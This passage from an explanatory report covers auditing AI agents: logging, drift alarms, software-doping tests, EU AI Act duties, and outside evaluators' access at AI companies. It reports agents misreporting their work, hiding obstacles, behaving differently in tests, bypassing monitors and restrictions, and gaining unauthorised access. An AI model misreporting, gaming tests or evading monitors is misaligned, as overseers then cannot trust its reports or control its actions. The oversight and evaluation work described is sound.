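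New versions of a model can be worse in ways that affect whether it should stay approved. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was not good enough at staying within its authorisation. A supplier that missed such a problem before release might pass it on to every agent that calls the model by name.

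A supplier could solve this by attesting its model's fingerprint with each batch of answers. Until suppliers do so, the software company has to rely on contracts that require notice of changes and on testing the model from outside. It could keep 200 borderline claims, run them every day and compare the decisions with those of the approved version. Borderline claims are best for detecting a change because a new model will probably still approve an obviously valid dental bill.

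Some decisions will differ from day to day even if the system has not changed. Suppose the approved version's decisions differ from the recorded ones on 5% of these claims, or about ten a day. An alarm set to go off at 20 differences in a day would then give a false alarm about once a year. If a new model's decisions differed on 15% of the claims, the alarm would go off on the first day about 98% of the time. But a change that affected only one rare disease would probably go unnoticed, so a daily test cannot replace notice of changes from the supplier.

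### What to log, and where

To find out whether the agent is doing only the approved work, an inspector needs a record of what it did. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* gives the example of an agent that issues a refund in seconds. The company may later have to explain which model ran, what data it used, which policy allowed the payment and who could have stopped it. An entry for one of the claims agent's payments might look like this:

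| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and claim | 14 May, 02:17, claim 88213 |
| Version | The fingerprints in force at that moment |
| Records opened | Policy, invoice, one earlier claim |
| Action attempted | Pay €640 to the clinic's account on file |
| Rule applied | Below the €1,000 ceiling for all invoices for this treatment |
| Person able to stop it | The on-call engineer |
| Result | The bank confirmed the payment at 02:18 |

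For a refusal, the log should also record what the claims handler saw, what they decided and why. It can refer to medical documents by number instead of copying them, so that it doesn't become a second store of patients' data.

The agent must not write this log itself. Nannini and colleagues cite a study in which deployed agents reported tasks as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise. More capable models do not necessarily report problems more reliably. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests these models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) uses the heading "Blocker Deception" for this problem. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, but an insurer would still be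 relying on the agent to follow those instructions.

The log should come from programs that the agent cannot alter, usually the tools themselves or a gateway between them and the agent. If the bank rejected the claims agent's payment, the agent might omit this from its summary and report the claim as settled, but the payment tool would have recorded the rejection.

The agent's written reasoning is a poor substitute for a log. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can produce a plausible explanation that need not reflect how it reached its decision. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz expects monitoring of the model's reasoning to lose much of its value, but accepts that monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape if they also see the model's actions.

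Someone at the insurer might also want to alter the log. *Article 14 at runtime*, a tool developer's post on a European Commission forum, recommends that each entry include a fingerprint of the one before it, so that changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. If the insurer holds the only copy, it could change an entry and recalculate all the later fingerprints, so the post is too optimistic in presenting this as a way to detect tampering without a trusted third party. Sending the latest fingerprint to the certification body every night would expose such a change, since the rewritten chain would no longer match the fingerprint sent.

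In a comment on the post, Remy Wehrung objects that recording each action can distract from asking why the organisation gave the agent those permissions. The developer replies that without such records, outsiders must rely on the organisation's account of how the agent used its permissions. An auditor needs both the records and the reasons for the permissions, because even a perfect log doesn't show whether the agent should have had access to, for example, children's medical files.

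### Checking sequences of actions

Inspectors can also use the log to look for harmful combinations of actions that each seem acceptable. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a database and then e-mails someone outside the organisation, which could leak confidential data. Access rights cannot prevent this if the agent needs both permissions for its work.

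Kaptein and colleagues propose a separate program that assesses each action before the agent takes it. The program estimates the probability of a violation from the agent's identity, its previous actions, its proposed next action and the state of the organisation. At the insurer, such a program could detect that a €900 payment was the second for the same €1,800 invoice. The program has to run outside the agent because nobody can independently audit or update checks built into the agent's own code, and an agent that can write code might bypass them.

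The proposal is conceptual and includes no experiments, and its three researchers are all affiliated with Kyvvu, a company in Nijmegen. A related paper, *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026), goes further by testing a monitor that converts an agent's run into a series of labelled events and checks them against GDPR rules. The tests used case studies from retail, customer support, healthcare and banking, as well as hostile inputs. Such a monitor only works for rules that someone has written in a form software can check, so it would not recognise a medically unnecessary treatment.

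### Drift

An agent's behaviour can move away from what the assessors approved without anyone changing its software. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an agent adapts, with different consequences under the AI Act:

- **Expected adaptation** includes choosing among documented tools or using information from earlier in the same session. It is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw it, tested it and included it in the original assessment.
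- **Continued learning** changes the model itself, for example by training it on users' conversations. If the original assessment did not cover this, it may be a substantial modification.
- **Emergent drift** happens when an agent finds new ways to combine its tools, or builds up a memory that gradually changes how it works. This is the hardest to classify, because nobody planned it and there may be no clear moment at which it began.

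Suppose the claims agent notes after each payment whether the clinic's invoice was in order. After six months it has hundreds of favourable notes about one large clinic and no longer opens the medical documents that come with its invoices. The agent has stopped doing part of the job the assessors tested, even though its model, instructions, tools and permissions all match their fingerprints.

One unusual decision is not evidence of drift, but an inspector can use snapshots of the agent's memory to check for it. The inspector could give the same claim to the agent 50 times with its March memory and 50 times with its present memory. If the agent paid the claim without opening the documents in five of the March runs and 20 of the present ones, the difference would be too large to put down to chance.

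Drift may also speed up. Nannini and colleagues cite research by Rath, which found that the performance of multi-agent systems did not deteriorate at a steady rate. A few stable months are therefore weak evidence that the next month will be stable.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider that cannot trace a high-risk agent's drift cannot lawfully sell the agent in the EU, because the provider cannot show that it still meets the Act's requirements. This is a reasonable reading of the Act, but they describe the requirements as already binding when the requirements do not yet apply.

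### An alarm for the claims agent

The insurer needs to decide how many violations should worry it. One is enough for a limit that software enforces, because if the agent pays €1,400 without approval even once, the payment tool is broken. Other operating limits depend on the agent's judgement, such as the rule that it must hand over claims with contradictory documents, and even a good agent will sometimes break these.

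Suppose the certification body approved the agent on the basis that at most 0.1% of its actions break these limits. The agent takes 7,000 actions a week, and reviewers check a random sample of 2,000. At that rate, they should find about two violations a week. In some weeks they will find four or five by chance, so an alarm set at three would often go off even if the agent still met the 0.1% limit.

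The Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare and independent events occur, gives the probability of finding exactly k violations when the expected number is λ:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λᵏ ÷ k!

At the approved rate, λ is 2,000 × 0.001 = 2. If the rate rises to 0.5%, λ is 10. Adding up the probabilities for each possible alarm level gives these results:

| Alarm sounds at | False alarms at the approved rate | Weeks in which it catches a rise to 0.5% |
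|---|---|---|
| 5 violations | 5.3% of weeks, or about every 19 weeks | 97% |
| 7 violations | 0.5% of weeks, or about every four years | 87% |
| 9 violations | 0.02% of weeks, or about every 80 years | 67% |

Seven is a sensible choice because the insurer would rarely investigate needlessly and would have less than a 2% chance of missing the rise two weeks in a row. In each week that the insurer missed the rise, the agent would break its limits about 35 times instead of seven.

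The same alarm is poor at detecting smaller changes. If the rate only doubled, to 0.2%, the alarm would sound in about 11% of weeks, so the insurer would wait about nine weeks on average for an alarm. It could detect the change sooner by also checking the combined results of several weeks.

A single alarm can also miss a problem in the refusals. The sample would include only about 160 of the 560 refusals the agent proposes each week. If 3% of refusals started breaking the limits while everything else stayed the same, the alarm would sound in only about half of weeks. The insurer could check all 560 refusals each week and set a separate alarm at four violations. That alarm would sound falsely in about 0.3% of weeks and would almost certainly catch the change in the first week.

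At five minutes per action, checking a sample of 2,000 takes 167 hours a week, the work of about four people. A sample of 500 would take 42 hours, but with an alarm set at four, it would catch the rise to 0.5% in only 24% of weeks. The insurer might save time by having a different model screen the actions first, provided that people also check some of those it passes.

The calculation assumes that violations are independent, but one clinic's new invoice layout might cause eight in a week. False alarms will therefore probably be more common than the table shows. An alarm should start an investigation, but it doesn't prove that the agent has drifted.

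### Software that behaves well only in tests

A system that deceived its assessors from the start can still match every fingerprint. Software doping means secretly adding functions that work against the user's interests. The best-known case is the diesel emissions scandal, in which manufacturers put illegal software into millions of cars over more than ten years.

Before a new car model could go on sale in the EU, its maker had to test it in a laboratory on the New European Driving Cycle, a fixed series of speeds. Because the test was always the same, software could easily recognise it. *Facets of Software Doping* (2018) illustrates this with a simplified controller. The normal version reads the throttle position and injects enough urea solution into the exhaust to reduce nitrogen oxides. The doped version does this only in conditions very close to the laboratory test and behaves differently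 in all others.

After the scandal, *Is your software on dope?* (2017) proposed a series of formal definitions of clean software. They deliberately leave out the maker's intentions, which a tester cannot observe. A definition that covers only the official test is useless, because the doped controller passes it. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *Software doping analysis for human oversight*, therefore use one that also covers inputs close to the test:

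if distance(input, test input) ≤ κᵢ, then distance(output, test output) ≤ κₒ

Here κᵢ is how far the input may depart from the official test, and κₒ is how much the output may then change. If a small change in the input causes a large change in the output, the software fails. The maker and the user, or a regulator acting for users, should agree on both numbers in advance.

Biewer and colleagues applied this to two Audi A6 diesels, one approved in 2020 and its successor from 2021. They allowed the speed to differ from the official cycle by up to 15 km/h at any moment. They allowed nitrogen oxide emissions to change by up to 88 mg/km for the older car and 40 mg/km for the newer one, matching the tolerances in road tests.

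The search for the worst permitted drive took up to 3,000 attempts, far too many to run on a real car, so the researchers recorded emissions on ordinary roads and used them to predict what each car would emit at a given speed and acceleration. A search program then varied the official cycle to make the predicted emissions change as much as possible.

| Car | Predicted on the official cycle | Predicted on the worst drive found | Change | Permitted change |
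|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 model | 86 mg/km | 182 mg/km | 96 | 88 |
| 2021 model | 9 mg/km | 11 mg/km | 2 | 40 |

The older car was predicted to fail narrowly and the newer one to pass easily, but these predictions are based on a handful of drives. Biewer and colleagues left it to future work to test the worst drives on a real car. Even a confirmed failure would not prove cheating, because harder acceleration can make an engine pollute more without any hidden function. The method mainly helps an investigator choose which drive to try.

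The claims agent's maker could also have a motive for doping, for example if it earns a fee for every claim the agent settles without a person. It could secretly program the agent to pay doubtful claims instead of handing them to a person, except when the claims look like a test, perhaps because they arrive in one batch with invented policy numbers. A tester could resubmit the same claims separately, at different times and with realistic policy numbers. These changes shouldn't affect the agent's decisions, so if it handed over 40 doubtful claims in the batch but only ten when they arrived separately, the tester would have strong grounds to examine the code.

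This approach also works if nobody intended the deception. A language model may have learned during training to recognise tests, and the tester can discover that it behaves differently during them, even without knowing why.

A small change is harder to define for claims than for speeds. Adding the word "not" to a doctor's letter barely changes the text but may reverse the right decision. Biewer and colleagues face a similar difficulty when they extend their method to fairness. In their example, a university uses software to score applicants, and a monitor compares each applicant's score with those of similar invented applicants. If the scores differ too much, the monitor alerts the employee who oversees the decisions. The employee still has to decide whether the gap is justified, because no formula can determine which differences between people should count.

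### Reporting, correcting and retesting

The AI Act sets out what has to happen when monitoring finds a serious problem in a high-risk system. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. The remaining duties depend on what the provider or deployer discovers:

| Duty | Who has it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend use and inform the provider and the authority | A deployer with reason to think the system presents a risk | Without undue delay |
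| Report a serious incident to the national authority | The provider | Within 15 days of becoming aware of it, 10 days for a death, or 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system | A provider with reason to think it breaks the Act's requirements | Immediately |
| Carry out a new conformity assessment | The provider | When the correction is a substantial modification |

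A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. For example, if the benefits office's system started refusing far more applicants of one ethnic origin after an update, the provider would probably have to report it as a breach of fundamental rights. The authority can restrict the system or order its withdrawal if the provider doesn't act.

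The deadlines start when the provider becomes aware of an incident, so a provider that monitors badly can report an incident late and still meet the deadline. Providers also depend on their customers for information. The company that sold the benefits system may never see the appeals unless its contract requires the office to share them.

Suppliers also need to share what they know with the organisations that use their systems. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft partly funded, argue that suppliers often keep knowledge of risks to themselves, usually for commercial reasons, and that some risks appear only when different companies' technologies interact. They want regulators to extend responsibility along the supply chain. That would help an insurer whose model supplier discovered a fault months before any claim went wrong.

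The provider should save a snapshot of the system before correcting it, because a hurried fix could destroy the only evidence of what went wrong. Until the provider has informed the authorities of the incident, the Act prohibits changes that could affect a later evaluation of its causes.

As with registration, a provider can argue that it has nothing to report until the rules defining a high-risk system apply in December 2027. The claims agent will probably remain outside these duties even then, but its certificate could require the same steps. Suppose the weekly check finds nine violations, seven of them involving a clinic that has changed its invoice layout. The insurer can save a snapshot, tell the certification body, send that clinic's claims to staff and keep the agent running on other claims while the software company corrects the instructions.

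The corrected agent needs a new fingerprint and new tests. To show with 95% confidence that violations are below 0.1%, testers would need to check about 3,000 new claims and find no violations, which would take 250 hours at five minutes per claim. A change control plan could allow a smaller test for a correction this narrow, combining the clinic's new invoices with the 200 borderline claims. The insurer should also use the log to find every claim the agent has decided since the layout changed, and have a person reopen them, because the weekly sample will have missed most of the people affected.

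## What auditors are allowed to see

An outside auditor can repeat the insurer's weekly check of the claims agent only if the insurer hands over the log. Without it, the auditor has weaker evidence and can confirm less about how closely anyone oversees the agent.

### Five kinds of access

Access to a system ranges from reading what its owner publishes to having a desk in the owner's building.

| Access | What the auditor can use | What it could confirm about the claims agent | What it leaves open |
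|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Policies, reports and certificates | The insurer promises that a handler approves every refusal | Whether the handler has time to do so properly |
| Queries to the system | Test claims | The agent proposes refusing some valid claims, and the payment tool blocks €1,400 | What the handler does with the proposals |
| Logs and staff interviews | Review times, override rates and staff's own accounts | The handler spends 45 seconds on each refusal and sees only a summary | Whether the log is complete and staff speak freely |
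| Model internals | The model's weights, internal activity and raw reasoning | The model shows signs of recognising tests | How people at the insurer use its output |
| Presence inside the company | Daily contact with staff, and a choice of what to examine next | Who responds when an alarm sounds, and how quickly | What happens after the auditor leaves |

Deeper access isn't always more useful. An auditor would learn more about the claims handler from a week of review times than from the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. Model internals matter more if the model might deceive people, for instance by behaving well only in tests.

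An auditor outside the company also depends on which records the company sends. Suppose the insurer sends the log for a week in August when few claims came in and the handler had two minutes for each refusal. An auditor working on site at the insurer could also open the log for January and ask the handler which week was typical.

### AI companies' own agents

Outsiders know least about the agents that AI developers use internally. These agents write code and run experiments, often with models that the public can't use yet, so outsiders can't send them test cases. They also don't refuse claims that people could then appeal. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) relays an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models bypassed monitors and guardrails. Most of the results are not public, and none of the incidents is known to have caused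 tangible harm.

Developers publish some information about how they supervise these agents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has an appendix on internal monitoring, with sections on automated checks run after an agent acts, reviews of code changes and classifiers that block actions. Readers can learn which safeguards exist, but they would need inside access to find out how easily an agent could get around them.

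The nonprofit METR has had such access several times. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a similar exercise from 21 July to 11 August. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found an exploit that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to bypass restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws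 that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this. The researchers could read OpenAI's internal code and talk to technical staff. Someone who could only send questions to the model would have had little chance of finding either flaw.

A company may not know everything its agents have done. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had used an agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while gathering material for METR, the company discovered a set of transcripts that the search had missed. That set contained a fourth incident, from January. An outside evaluator's request for material can therefore be useful even before the evaluator reads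 any of it.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude, the company's own model, reviewed without finding any other case as severe. Reading the flagged transcripts at one minute each would have taken people 153,000 hours, or about 14 years for a team of six. Even evaluators with complete access have to let software choose most of what they read.

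### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's report argues that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment (acting against their developers' intentions). It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to be severely misaligned without anyone noticing, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

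METR published its assessment of this argument on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. A year earlier, METR also had other internal materials, written answers and interviews with staff for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

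The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement therefore provides little reassurance about later models, which may not be safe if they are more capable.

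The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could reasonably have formed too favourable a view. The reviewers could tell the public that the withheld examples made the monitoring look worse, but readers cannot check this for themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments.

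METR's next review used much more evidence. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, METR analysed internal data supplied over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

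This time Anthropic made extensive redactions, which limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. Deeper access gave METR a better basis for its conclusions but also meant that more of the evidence was too sensitive to publish.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that someone could clearly prove or disprove. This is a strong objection to certifying that a company's overall risk is low, but a weaker one to checking particular claims about oversight. For example, an evaluator with reliable logs could check a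 company's claims that its monitor examines 99% of its agents' actions and that a person looks at every serious alert within an hour.

### Evaluators inside the company

Some evaluators now work inside AI companies for months, as government examiners do in large banks. Anthropic announced its arrangements on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The details in this table come partly from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and statements quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

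| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who is admitted | Six METR staff have the deepest of three levels of access, while SecureBio, which reviews biological risks, has the lowest | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each for an agreed topic |
| What they can see | Roughly what the company's own risk assessment teams see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | What each assessment needs, which may include unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems |
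| Who may publish | METR can publish without approval, but evaluators at the lowest level need it | The assessors publish their own findings |
| What the company may remove or delay | It can require redactions in narrow categories, which METR may publicly dispute | It can redact confidential information and request delays |

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Apollo's team of six, for example, has four months to assess four claims, including that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Apollo's narrower task partly answers Cotra's objection because it starts with specific claims, but an assessor who found a serious problem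 outside those claims might be unable to pursue it.

Apollo's terms also let it publish information from discussions with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Information about oversight that exists only in name often comes from such discussions. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that nobody has read the monitor's night-time alerts for a month. If the alert system records who opens each alert, Apollo can check the records and publish the finding. If it doesn't, and OpenAI declines to confirm the account, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions.

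Both companies' terms are better than those of OpenAI's summer pilot. The pilot's two researchers had escorts and used devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public received a broad summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

### What staff may tell an evaluator

On 9 October, between the pilot and the November agreements, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI calls the matter a "breach of trust" and says an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It denies dismissing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out.

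The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replies that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

An outsider cannot tell from these accounts whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule. A company may have good grounds to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, even if they went to a trusted evaluator. But whichever account is right, employees who see colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute involving METR have a reason to tell evaluators less, and the evaluators might never know what was withheld.

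An evaluation agreement would help both sides if it named the subjects staff may discuss and the channels they should use, and protected anyone who followed those rules. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

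California's SB 53, which covers developers of the largest AI models, protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the authority to act. Its list of recipients does not include outside evaluators.

### Why companies withhold information

Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything relevant to safety because some information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, defended the redactions to the November review in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but said the details of what was speeding up Anthropic's research were commercially sensitive. McCandlish added that publishing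 them could have shown others how to go faster, increasing the risks METR was worried about.

Companies also fear that evaluators will take secrets to rivals. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, which lets it compare them, but a careless employee could pass information from one to the other. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture partly for this reason, though it says it generally tries to share this information, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

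Evaluators are also targets for hackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public models, and that in May attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

These reasons justify hiding some facts much more than others. A description of a new training method could be valuable to a rival, and details of an unpatched flaw could help an attacker. Neither would gain much from knowing what share of serious alerts a person read within an hour, but the public would learn a lot about oversight from that figure. Evaluators could negotiate a short list of such figures that the company agrees in advance not to redact.

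### Who pays the auditor

An auditor paid by the company it audits has another reason to hold back. If a certification body earns €200,000 a year from the software company, it may lose that customer by refusing a certificate, and a reputation for strictness may drive away others.

METR avoids this conflict by relying on donations and not accepting payment for its work, although companies provide it with access and tokens, the units in which they sell use of their models. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Donations can support a few expert organisations, but they are an uncertain way to fund audits of thousands of deployments, and donors may have their own views on which risks matter.

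Some critics argue that financial independence is not enough either. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke its authority, and that the two organisations are too close socially. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those people. Gyges compares this with accounting, where having lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as a conflict of interest.

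METR has published criticism of Anthropic despite these ties. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support its own conclusion. That doesn't answer Gyges's point about authority, since Anthropic admitted METR voluntarily.

A regulator could reduce these conflicts by choosing the auditors and paying them from a levy on the industry. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with a similar arrangement for auditing factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The experiment assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others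 repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

Testing an agent is harder than measuring smoke, so assigning auditors at random could send an insurer one who knows nothing about medical claims. A regulator would have to draw at random from qualified firms only, and there are few at present. It would also have to raise the money for the assessments. If each cost €100,000, assessing 500 agents that can refuse people essential services would cost €50 million.

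Other remedies are cheaper but also have drawbacks. Replacing auditors every three years would limit how close they became to the company, but a new team that needed four months to learn the company's systems would spend 11% of its term doing so. Banning auditors from selling advice to the companies they audit would remove a conflict of interest, but some firms might stop auditing because advice pays better.

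### Powers that companies cannot refuse

Public authorities can demand some of the access that companies now give evaluators voluntarily. Under Article 74 of the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must give market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, full access to their documentation and to their training, validation and testing data, where the authorities need it. An authority can obtain the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and if documents and tests have proved insufficient. EU product law also lets authorities carry out inspections without notice. But authorities will have little to enforce with these powers until the duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027.

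The claims agent would probably remain outside them even then. A data protection authority could still investigate the insurer under the GDPR, which lets it demand information and gain access to premises. The authority could obtain the claims handler's review times even if the insurer did not want to share them.

AI developers' internal agents mostly fall outside the high-risk category as well. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents about general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself, if necessary through their source code. However, the Act largely exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so it is unclear how far the Office could investigate a model that a company uses only internally.

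In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission is using its general power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices to seek documents and testimony from AI companies. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

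Such a demand can give investigators access to people and documents that a company would not volunteer. If a developer told customers that people supervise its agents around the clock, investigators could ask for the staff rota and question the night shift. But the commission's power depends on showing that a practice is unfair or deceptive. A company that made no promises about supervision would be harder to challenge, however little it supervised its agents.

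SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from using their own models internally. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risk from internal use, normally every three months. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

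SB 53 leaves the assessment to the developer and doesn't require an outside auditor. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the campaigner Nathan Calvin objects that Anthropic's separate "frontier compliance framework" contains no binding provisions on internal deployments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the framework as necessary for flexibility. Calvin also objects that a draft federal bill Anthropic shared with Congress would override significant parts of state law. Amodei accepts that the company could have handled this better.

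Legislators could combine the strengths of both approaches by requiring developers to give access to evaluators whom a regulator chooses. The evaluators would bring expertise that the regulator may lack, and developers could not end their access after an unfavourable report. The regulator would share responsibility for any secrets that leaked, so it would need to check the evaluators' security before sending them in.
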